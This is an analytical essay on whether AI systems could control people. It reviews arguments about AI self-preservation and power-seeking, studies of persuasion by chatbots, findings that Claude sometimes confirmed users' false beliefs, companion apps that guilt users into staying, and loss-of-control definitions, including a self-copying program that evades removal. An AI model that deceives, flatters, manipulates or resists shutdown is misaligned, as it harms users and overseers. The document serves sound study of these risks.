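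The argument from requisite variety also assumes that everything the stronger party can do counts as a disturbance. If the stronger party shares the weaker party's goal, its abilities count as responses instead. A patient who needs an operation can do little more than consent or refuse, while his surgeon knows many ways to deal with bleeding and infection. A better surgeon makes it easier for him to get what he wants. But if she wanted to kill him, the same gap in ability would leave him no chance against her in the operating theatre. The patient's control over the result therefore depends much more on the surgeon's goals than on the size of that gap, and he may have trouble finding out what her goals are.

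### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that intelligent machines would have no desire to oppose people. He called it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, he wrote, because they live in social hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. Among humans, the smartest people aren't usually the ones in charge, and many politicians employ staff smarter than themselves. LeCun expected people to design AI systems like these staff members, who are brilliant but don't want the boss's job.

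LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a desire to rule. Orangutans are an imperfect example, though, because adult males fight each other over females.

The usual reply is that a machine could seek control without desiring it. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep its employees' business trips running smoothly. The system then has a reason to protect its access to the company's credit card and to avoid being switched off, because otherwise it can't book flights. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version of this argument, which is that resources, survival and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to pursue them. Hinton's prediction that AI will try to stay alive and get more control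 rests on the same idea.

The comparison with staff is also less reassuring than it sounds. A minister's aide may follow orders partly because he can sack her, and because she would go to prison if she forged his signature. She also can't make a thousand copies of herself, as an AI might. And some subordinates do take over, as Stalin did after building up his power from an administrative post in the Communist Party.

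It is hard to say how far existing AI systems behave this way. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged such a loss "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. This rating isn't an estimate of how likely the loss is. Many of the tests used artificial settings, and none of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the assessment can't show much about today's most capable ones.

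According to illuminem, LeCun responded to Hinton's proposal by saying that designers should hard-wire "submission to humans" and "empathy" into AI, along with simple rules such as not running people over. This brings him closer to Hinton than their dispute suggests, since both men now rely on designers to shape AI systems' goals. But submission and care lead to different actions when someone asks for something harmful. For example, a caring nurse would give a baby an injection it needed even if the baby could order her to stop, while a submissive nurse would obey.

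### Humans who obey ants

Even if the designers succeed in making the more capable party sincerely want to do what the other one asks, it may be unclear what doing so would involve. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this problem through seven short imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. These humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, rather than just look after them as a kind zookeeper might.

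In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their usual tasks. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get intense satisfaction from killing anteaters. They eventually breed anteaters on vast farms, release them next to the colonies and spear them there. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

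The next three memoirs describe humans who work under tighter rules, and in each case a fungus kills many of the ants. One group may study the fungus but may not change its own behaviour in response. Another may only give the ants information. It can tell them where food and predators are, but it can't explain infection. The third group may act on what it learns, but only in ways that ants would recognise, so it leads infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

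In the sixth memoir, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, so humans spread through the galaxy building laboratories to protect it. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand, and decides to put some ants on spaceships travelling close to the speed of light.

The ants have some real control in the first memoir, because they want bridges built and anteaters killed, and the humans do both. But they lose their colonies to something they have no concept of. In the last memoir, the ants control little, if anything, about the spaceships. They can't have a will about space travel, just as Ingham's river can't have one about the land around it. The Council is making the decision itself, however kind and careful it may be.

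A baby has no view about vaccines either, and its mother also has to guess what it would want if it understood them. But the baby will grow up and can then tell her whether she judged well, which the ants will never be able to do.

The ants might do better to specify results and leave the methods to the humans, as a rider leaves the footing to her horse. Ants could perhaps notice that a colony was dying, even if they couldn't understand why. If they had asked the humans to keep colonies alive, the humans could have used the antifungal drug. The second memoir shows the weakness of this approach. The ants could also see the number of dead anteaters, but the humans met that target in a way that left the ants worse off. A target protects the ants only against harms whose effects they can perceive.

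Conitzer doesn't claim that AI will be as far above humans as humans are above ants. He considers that AI might get only a little further than the best human experts, in which case people could still follow the important decisions with enough time and help. He is sceptical, partly because people still have so little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery. He also thinks AI could be dangerous while it still understands the world less well than people do, for example by being much faster than them at engineering a deadly organism. People would then easily understand what they wanted to prevent, and coarse limits might be enough.

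### Is lasting control over AI impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes four types of control over AI, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that he would benefit from a workout.

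The passenger has less say at each step, but he needs to know less about driving. By the usual tests, delegated control isn't human control, and Yampolskiy agrees that the AI is in control in this case. It is also the type most like Hinton's example of the mother. Uuk and colleagues focus on the two middle types and say developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

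Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types can guarantee both safety and control. He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone orders an AI system, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it isn't following the order. So there is at least one order it can't follow, which means nobody has complete explicit control over it.

The paradox is sound but doesn't show much. A recruit couldn't obey a sergeant who shouted "Disobey!" either, but the sergeant could still march him across the parade ground. Yampolskiy has since accepted a good part of this objection. In a survey, he and Mario Brcic acknowledge that the proof concerns only explicit control under degenerate conditions, and that it applies equally to attempts to control a human being or even oneself.

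The case against the other types is less formal. Delegated control might mean that an AI system acts on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Yampolskiy objects that those wiser people would not be us, and might want things that we would hate. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that each give up some control for some safety. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," he writes. This is true when someone insists on doing something dangerous, because a machine can't both obey him and keep him safe, but it isn't true in general. If a passenger asks his car to stop and it pulls over on the hard shoulder, it obeys him and keeps him safe.

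Yampolskiy and Brcic also cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something harmful. But developers need to check only the systems they intend to run, and they could in principle choose ones that are easy to check. Yampolskiy himself says that people can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, though it is much less clear that anyone could verify a system powerful enough to be worth worrying about.

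Yampolskiy's pessimism is more convincing about how long people could stay in control. Suppose they have a 1% chance each year of permanently losing control of AI. Their chance of keeping it for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 500 years it is less than 1%. Any constant risk, however small, makes failure almost certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Lasting control therefore requires the risk to keep shrinking. Yampolskiy expects it to grow, because he thinks that as AI systems become more capable, they also become more autonomous and people's control over them declines.

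Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that limits on what anyone can prove rule out 100% guarantees of security. But people run hospitals and nuclear power stations without such guarantees. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety doesn't exist when the survival of humanity is at stake. This goes too far, because a 1% risk of extinction, though appalling, is much better than a 50% risk. The proofs don't show which of these is closer to the actual risk.

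### Is control over AI desirable?

In 2022 the philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned an assumption behind most of this debate, that people should want as much control over AI as they can get. He argued that people generally admire self-control but think it is wrong to want complete control over another person. Robots that look and act like humans create a dilemma, because it may be unsafe not to control them and distasteful to control them completely. Nyholm doubts that any robot will really be a person, but he worries that a robot can represent one, so that treating it as a slave symbolises something deeply wrong.

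Nyholm suggests that companies avoid making humanlike robots unless they have a strong reason, as the makers of a therapy robot for autistic children might. He prefers AI systems that people can think of as extensions of their own agency. Controlling one of these would be a kind of self-control.

The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody wants complete control. A jealous man may want to control what his partner wears and whom she meets, but not how often she blinks. Vacek thinks the issue is *considerable* control, and that it is often acceptable to have this over another person. The head of a research project should make sure the team does its work, and a teacher can stop pupils from smoking in the classroom. The role also limits this control, so an employer may check an employee's work but should not interfere with her religion. Vacek leaves open whether controlling a humanlike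 robot is more like being a reasonable employer or a toxic partner.

Vacek's point about complete control seems right, since people only want to control particular things about each other. Her examples of acceptable control are less conclusive, because an employee can resign, a pupil will eventually leave school, and the law protects both. A robot whose owner can rewrite its goals has no such protection. This wouldn't matter to the robot if it had no mind. But if it were a person, shaping its goals might be both a less capable party's best chance of controlling it and the hardest method to justify. An employer who could program his staff to love their work would control them far more firmly than any contract could, much as the neuroscientists controlled Professor Plum.

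## How much do AI systems influence people, and is any of it control?

AI systems already change what people believe and do, and researchers have measured by how much. By the tests used earlier, this influence is control if it serves a goal, is adjusted in response to feedback, and succeeds even when people resist it or hear competing messages. It also matters whose goal it serves, because a chatbot, the company that built it and the person using it may have different goals.

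### Persuasion by conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports probably the most demanding contest so far between AI and human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

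The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most came back for a second attempt after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the neutral chat |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
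| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 12.9 points |

The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

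In a separate experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI for real donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

### From an average to a person

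An average shift of 12.9 points could mean that everybody moved 12.9 points, or that one person in five moved about 65 points and the rest didn't move.

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. For every 100 opponents, the AI won over about 16 more than the human persuaders did. The AI may not have persuaded all of the 48%, because some people answer differently when asked the same question twice. A change of sides can also be small. If the dividing line is 50, a move from 45 to 55 counts as a change of sides, but a much larger move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

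Signing a petition is a clearer outcome, since people either do it or don't. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to people for about seven minutes on average, then offered them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had talked to one about a neutral topic. By Dahl's measure, the AI's power over signing was about 0.2.

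So about 20 people in every 100 signed because of the conversation, or more if it also put some people off. As with the railway's extra passengers, we can't tell from the figure who they were, and the signers may not know whether they were among them. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly getting sympathisers to act, which is much easier than converting opponents.

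*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference. That was roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found effects of around 10 points.

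A shift of 3.9 points on this scale matters mainly for people who were close to undecided. A Trump supporter who starts at 90 and ends at 86 will still vote for Trump, so the shift does not amount to 3.9% of the vote.

### Would it work outside a paid study?

The most serious objection is that the researchers paid people to take part. Most people don't spend 15 minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger, and they can delete an unwanted campaign message.

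This objection has two partial replies. An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), let people stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they carried on for seven on average. Political campaigns now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. But the objection still seems mostly right. An AI can't persuade anyone who isn't listening, so its influence over the public depends heavily on who can get people's attention.

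Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the voter experiment knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. Expecting persuasion may have put participants on their guard, but agreeing to listen may also have made them unusually open to it. It therefore isn't clear whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a campaign.

A second objection is that opinions may drift back, and they largely do. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Five to ten months after the debating contest, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

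It is still surprising that a single short chat had any measurable effect after so long. A company whose chatbot talks to someone every day also wouldn't need the effect of any one conversation to last. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people get used to them.

The third objection is that people who rate their own opinions may say what they think the researchers want to hear. The petitions and donations partly answer this, because they were real acts. But in the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. A large shift in opinion is therefore poor evidence of a large shift in behaviour. The acts were also easy. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing a vote or a job.

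Participants in these experiments also heard from only one side. In a real election, a voter who has talked to one party's chatbot may hear from the other party's the next day. If the two are equally persuasive, much of their influence could cancel out, as Ingham argues happens when rival parties compete for the public.

### Steering and pushing

A persuader with good feedback would notice which arguments were working on a particular person and adjust. The 2025 study tested how much this helps, using 76,977 people, 707 political issues and 19 AI models, the newest from spring 2025.

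In one version, the AI drafted at least 12 possible replies at every turn. A second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, then picked the reply it predicted would change the person's mind most. This is a kind of feedback loop, because the prediction took into account everything the person had said so far. But the feedback was poor, because the system got no measure of the person's actual opinion until the conversation was over.

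Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models and about 0.6 points for the commercial ones. Giving the AI personal information about someone, such as their age, party and reasons for their view, added less than half a point on average. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked about as well as the best of these methods. The average shift was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be persuasive.

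So the AI in these experiments did little that could be called steering. It tried to persuade everyone in a similar way, more like the railway cutting its fares than a rider correcting a horse, and it was more persuasive when it made more claims.

Whoever writes the AI's instructions can choose which way it pushes opinion. The positions included some from the left and some from the right, and the models argued for whichever they were told to. This partly meets Dennett's "whichever" requirement, but only for average opinion, not for any particular listener.

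The claims also became less accurate as their number grew. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the later contest with human persuaders, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

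This comes close to manipulation by trickery, but the falsehoods don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, though they still misled anyone who believed them.

### One message to 61 million people

A message's influence over a population depends on how many people it reaches and how strongly it affects each of them. The best-known demonstration, which did not involve a chatbot, took place on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Roughly 600,000 others saw a reminder without the pictures, and another 600,000 or so saw no reminder.

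Robert Bond and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2012, after checking millions of users against public voting records. They estimated that the reminder with pictures produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 among friends of the people who saw it. The second figure is less certain because it depends on estimating how voting spreads between friends. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Get-out-the-vote messages usually have less effect in a major election, when voters are already hearing from many other campaigners, so the repeat was a useful test of whether the reminder worked alongside rival messages.

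The reminder directly produced about one extra vote for every thousand people who saw it. By Dahl's measure, Facebook's power over a typical user's turnout was therefore about 0.001, compared with 0.2 for the AI that collected signatures, though the comparison is rough because voting and signing a petition are different acts. But Facebook reached 60 million people in a day by adding a box to a page they were already looking at, which works out to about 60,000 extra votes. To produce 60,000 signatures at 20 per 100 conversations, the AI would need to talk to 300,000 people, about twenty times as many as took part in the petition experiments.

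Raising turnout is also different from controlling an election. Facebook's reminder went to supporters of every party. In 2014 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that a platform could show such a message only to people likely to vote for the side it preferred. That could decide a very close race, such as Florida's in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but it wouldn't change the winner of most elections because they aren't close enough.

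### Recommendation feeds

A social media feed influences people for much longer than a reminder does. Its algorithm ranks posts mainly by how likely a user is to click on them, watch them or respond. It then records what the user does and ranks the next posts accordingly, which creates a feedback loop aimed at the user's attention.

To test what else the feed changes, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment began in the summer of 2023 and lasted about seven weeks.

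Switching from the plain feed to the algorithm made people 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X. It also moved their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one.

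By contrast, people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the plain one held much the same opinions as people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. This is probably because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after it was switched off. An earlier experiment found no political effect from turning off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram, but it may have missed a lasting effect like this because its participants had already used those algorithms for years.

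The political shift was real and outlasted its cause, but nothing in the experiment shows that anyone intended it. A feed designed to get clicks may change opinions as a side effect, just as a timber company may wipe out gorillas without intending to. X's owners could also have wanted the shift, and the effect on users would look the same. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to see how the company chose its ranking rules.

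In another experiment, the researchers did have a social goal. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five new ways of ranking posts, most of them meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. On average, hostility fell by 0.03 standard deviations. People's ratings of the two parties, each out of 100, moved about 1.5 points closer together.

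This is a very small effect for six months of deliberate effort. The researchers expect a platform could have a larger one, partly because their extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people posted. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that whoever ranks the posts can set people's feelings at will.

### Advice from Claude

Most people who use a chatbot want help with things like code, a cover letter or an argument with a boyfriend, and the chatbot hasn't been instructed to change their minds. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, so this is largely a company's study of its own product, though the findings are not flattering.

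The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really the user's own, or with actions that went against the user's values. They call this risk disempowerment potential, and an AI model rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe in each conversation.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told people over dozens of messages that they were right to think the government or their relatives were stalking them. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 76,000 of them.

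Milder cases were much more common, at least on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% of health conversations and fewer than 1% of software conversations. In a moderate case, someone might regularly ask Claude whether she is a good person, or let it decide what she should do about a job offer. Because the study counted conversations rather than people, it can't show whether many users have a conversation like this now and then or a few have one every day.

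The researchers also found signs of actual harm: users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about one in 5,500. Some people sent their partner a message that Claude had written and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since a user who regrets something may never tell Claude. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same people would have reached the same belief, or sent an equally bad message, without Claude.

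Users often did much of the steering. They typically asked Claude for confirmation, got it, and asked for more. If someone wants to hear that her ex is a narcissist and keeps asking until the chatbot agrees, she has more control over its answer than it has over her belief, though the result can still be bad for her.

User ratings also create a slower feedback loop, because developers partly train chatbots on what users like. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. Training on those ratings could make a chatbot more likely to flatter people, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models used to score Claude's answers and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering replies. Disempowerment potential also became more common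 in the conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the mix of people who gave ratings may have changed.

### Companions that don't want you to leave

Some companies sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and the main worry about them is emotional dependence. The evidence is mixed. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

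This is reassuring about three weeks of use assigned by researchers, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who has chosen a chatbot as her partner and talked to it for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, because users have less contact with other people. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people in 2025, those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Neither finding shows how much of the harm the chatbot caused.

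The most troubling evidence comes from an audit of six companion apps, which found that five responded with emotional pressure when a user said goodbye. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted that she would miss something, and some described the character physically holding her back. In an experiment with members of the general public, these replies made people stay longer.

### Which of these effects are control?

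| Effect | Is there a goal? | Does feedback steer it? | Does it survive resistance and rivals? | Whose goal is it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A persuasive chatbot changes an opinion | Yes | A little, through the person's replies | It moves opponents, but most of the effect fades within months, and rival chatbots are untested | Whoever wrote its instructions |
| Facebook's reminder raises turnout | Yes | Hardly, since the message is fixed in advance | It worked again in a busier election | Facebook's |
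| A feed keeps people scrolling | Yes | Yes, through clicks and viewing time | Partly, since people can leave and other apps compete | The platform's |
| X's feed moves opinions to the right | None shown | None shown | It lasts after the feed is switched off | Unknown |
| Claude confirms a false belief | None shown | Yes, but often the user does the steering | Users seldom push back | Often the user's |
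| A companion app delays a goodbye | Probably | Yes, it reacts when the user tries to leave | Partly, since the user can still close the app | Probably the company's |

AI systems come closest to controlling people when they affect how people spend their time. When a companion app shows a departing user pleas to stay, it is correcting a disturbance, much as a thermostat turns up the heat when someone opens a window. A feed does the same less dramatically when it replaces posts that bore someone. But this control is narrow and fairly weak. In the X experiment, 82% of people on the algorithmic feed used the site at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those on the plain feed.

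A political campaign could, in principle, turn persuasion into control of a population's average opinion. It would have to talk to enough voters, poll them regularly and change its arguments when the polls moved the wrong way. Each part exists, but none of these experiments combined them against an opponent doing the same.

None of the experiments shows an AI system deciding for itself to change somebody's mind. Researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade people. If a campaign used one, it would be using the chatbot to pursue the campaign's own goal.

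Unlike a campaign, the developer decides which positions its models will argue for and how well. If two rival parties relied on the same company's model, the company could make it slightly less persuasive for one of them, and neither party might notice. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power in this way even if every campaign has equal access to it. Like Ingham's newspaper owner, a supplier would have this power even if it never interfered.

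## Which meaning of control matters when asking whether AI could control humans?

People who warn that AI could control humans usually mean that AI itself would be in charge, not that a company might use its chatbots to influence an election. Even so, the warning could express any of five claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

| Claim | What the system would need | What would count as evidence | How people could resist |
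| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI influences people | A way to reach them, and some effect on what they think or do | People who use it differ from similar people who don't | Ignore it, or listen to other sources as well |
| AI controls particular people | A target for a person, feedback about her, and enough responses to counter what she does | She ends up wherever the system steers her, in varied circumstances | Leave, get help from others, or hide what she is doing |
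| AI controls collective outcomes | Levers that reach many people, and a measure of the total | The total follows the target when the target changes, and recovers after shocks | Act together, or take the levers away |
| AI controls the conditions people depend on | Power over food, money, work or energy that nobody can override | People can't restore or replace what the system withholds | Keep alternatives, and keep the ability to switch the system off |
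| AI controls minds | A way to produce a chosen belief or desire without the person's own judgement | Unwilling people acquire chosen beliefs that outlast the pressure | Keep their thinking private, and keep friends outside the system's reach |

Experiments have already shown that AI influences people. The other claims need their own evidence, and most of them can be true without the others. If an AI system ran a city's water supply and nobody could override it, it would control something everyone there depends on, even if it never changed anyone's opinion. A chatbot might gain close control over one lonely man and have no effect on anyone else.

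Each claim also has a version in which a person uses AI to control other people. If a dictator picks the target and can change it, the dictator is in control through the AI. The AI itself is in control only if it pursues a target that no person set, or that no person can still change.

Control over conditions deserves the most attention of the five meanings. It can determine whether people live or die, and it requires very little knowledge of them.

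### A country of ten million

Imagine a country of ten million people, half of whom work. One AI system approves all loans and mortgages, matches applicants to jobs and ranks the news. In an ordinary year about 100,000 workers move to the north, and the system's target for this year is 200,000.

The system can't predict which workers will move. It lists northern jobs first, makes northern mortgages cheaper and gives more space to pleasant stories about northern towns. This raises each worker's chance of moving from 2% to 4%. If the workers decide independently, the standard deviation of the number who move is √(5,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 440, so that number will usually be within 900 of the system's target.

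Its predictions about individuals get worse. The guess that any given worker would stay put was right 98% of the time before the campaign and is right only 96% of the time now.

In practice the workers wouldn't decide independently, since a slump in northern mining would discourage them all at once. But the system counts the moves each month. If only 70,000 people have moved by the end of June, it can cut mortgage rates further and aim for 130,000 in the second half of the year. So it controls, within limits, how many people move.

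The system has much less control over whether a particular nurse, Marta, moves north. By Dahl's measure, its power over her decision is 0.02. But it has complete control over whether she gets a mortgage, and it can refuse her one without predicting anything, because the refusal is its own act. If it turned her down for every loan and every job, she might emigrate, live with her sister or start an underground newspaper. Even if the system had no idea which she would do, being unpredictable would not get her a job.

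Suppose a trade union persuades 300,000 workers to refuse to move. The number who move should fall by 12,000, far more than chance could explain. But the system can make up the loss by raising everyone else's chance of moving from 4% to about 4.3%. If its best offer gives a worker a 5% chance of moving, it will still reach 200,000 moves until more than a million workers, or one in five, refuse.

Taking away one of the system's means of influence could work better. Suppose a foreign bank offered equally cheap mortgages all over the country, and the system's best offer then gave each worker only a 3% chance of moving. The total couldn't rise above about 150,000, even if no one refused to go.

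You can't tell who is in control from the number of people who move. A minister may have chosen the target and be free to lower it. Or the designers may have told the system only to avoid bad loans, and it favoured the north because houses there were safer collateral. It would then have hugely influenced migration without controlling it. The most worrying possibility is that the system adopted the target itself, and that nobody can turn it off without stopping every loan and job application in the country.

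None of this requires mind control. A worker who takes a cheap mortgage and a better job may be using her judgement perfectly well.

### Loss of control in official definitions

Most official definitions concern the opposite relation, people's control over AI. The best known comes from the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts help produce under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2025 edition defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

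*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a revised version from the 2026 edition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The revision makes it easier to classify a system that people could stop only by causing terrible harm. The system in the imaginary country might be an example if turning it off meant no one could borrow or find work for a year.

The European Union has a code of practice to help makers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makers following the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to Barrett and colleagues.

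Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't shut down the copies. Read literally, the EU definition might cover this situation, but the Safety Report's definition wouldn't as long as each copy did what its user wanted.

Harmful manipulation is the item on the EU's list that concerns what AI does to people. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the code's definition, which covers risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", and the methods are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The word "enabling" means the manipulator can be a person using the model. The definition doesn't require the distortion to be reliable, so it covers much influence that falls short of control.

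| Definition | Who loses or gains control | Would it cover a dictator who uses an obedient AI to rule ten million people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control, Safety Report | Everyone loses control of an AI system | No, because the dictator controls the system |
| Loss of control, EU code | Humans lose control of a model | No, because the dictator can still direct it |
| Harmful manipulation, EU code | Someone, or an AI system, gains influence over people | Yes, if it distorts their beliefs or behaviour, but not if it only cuts off their wages |

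An AI could also be outside human control without controlling any humans. If a program copied itself across thousands of hijacked servers and nobody could remove it, it would be outside human control even if it only played chess against itself.

Some researchers do describe AI controlling people. Barrett and colleagues mention Anthony Aguirre's idea of "control inversion", in which an AI system comes to control the humans who were supposed to control it. They also describe a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, and passive loss, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that humans might release a highly autonomous system on purpose, or AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

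Loss of control also comes in degrees. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Charlotte Stix and others that rates it by how much harm it does and how hard it is to stop. If the loan system wrongly rejected a few hundred people for an afternoon, that would be a "deviation". If it froze every bank account for a day before engineers fixed it, that would be "bounded" loss of control. Loss of control would be "strict" only if the harm was severe and the engineers couldn't stop it.

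### Losing control when nobody gains it

People can lose control even if no AI system takes it from them. Chin and colleagues argue that the debate should start with what people would no longer be able to do. They treat control as the ability to set and reach goals, and many things without goals of their own can destroy that ability.

One of their examples is a court that receives a flood of fake evidence made with AI. Suppose its experts can examine 50 disputed recordings a month, but 500 arrive. Judges then have to decide nine in ten of these disputes without an expert's opinion. The court has lost much of its ability to find out the truth because it lacks the requisite variety. Yet nobody controls the court, since each forger only wants to win one case.

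Chin and colleagues give other examples, such as people who lose a skill after relying on AI for too long, and companies that lay off staff because they wrongly believe AI can replace them. They also point out that a party can lose control at one level and keep it at another. If judges can't cope with fake recordings, a legislature can still change the rules of evidence.

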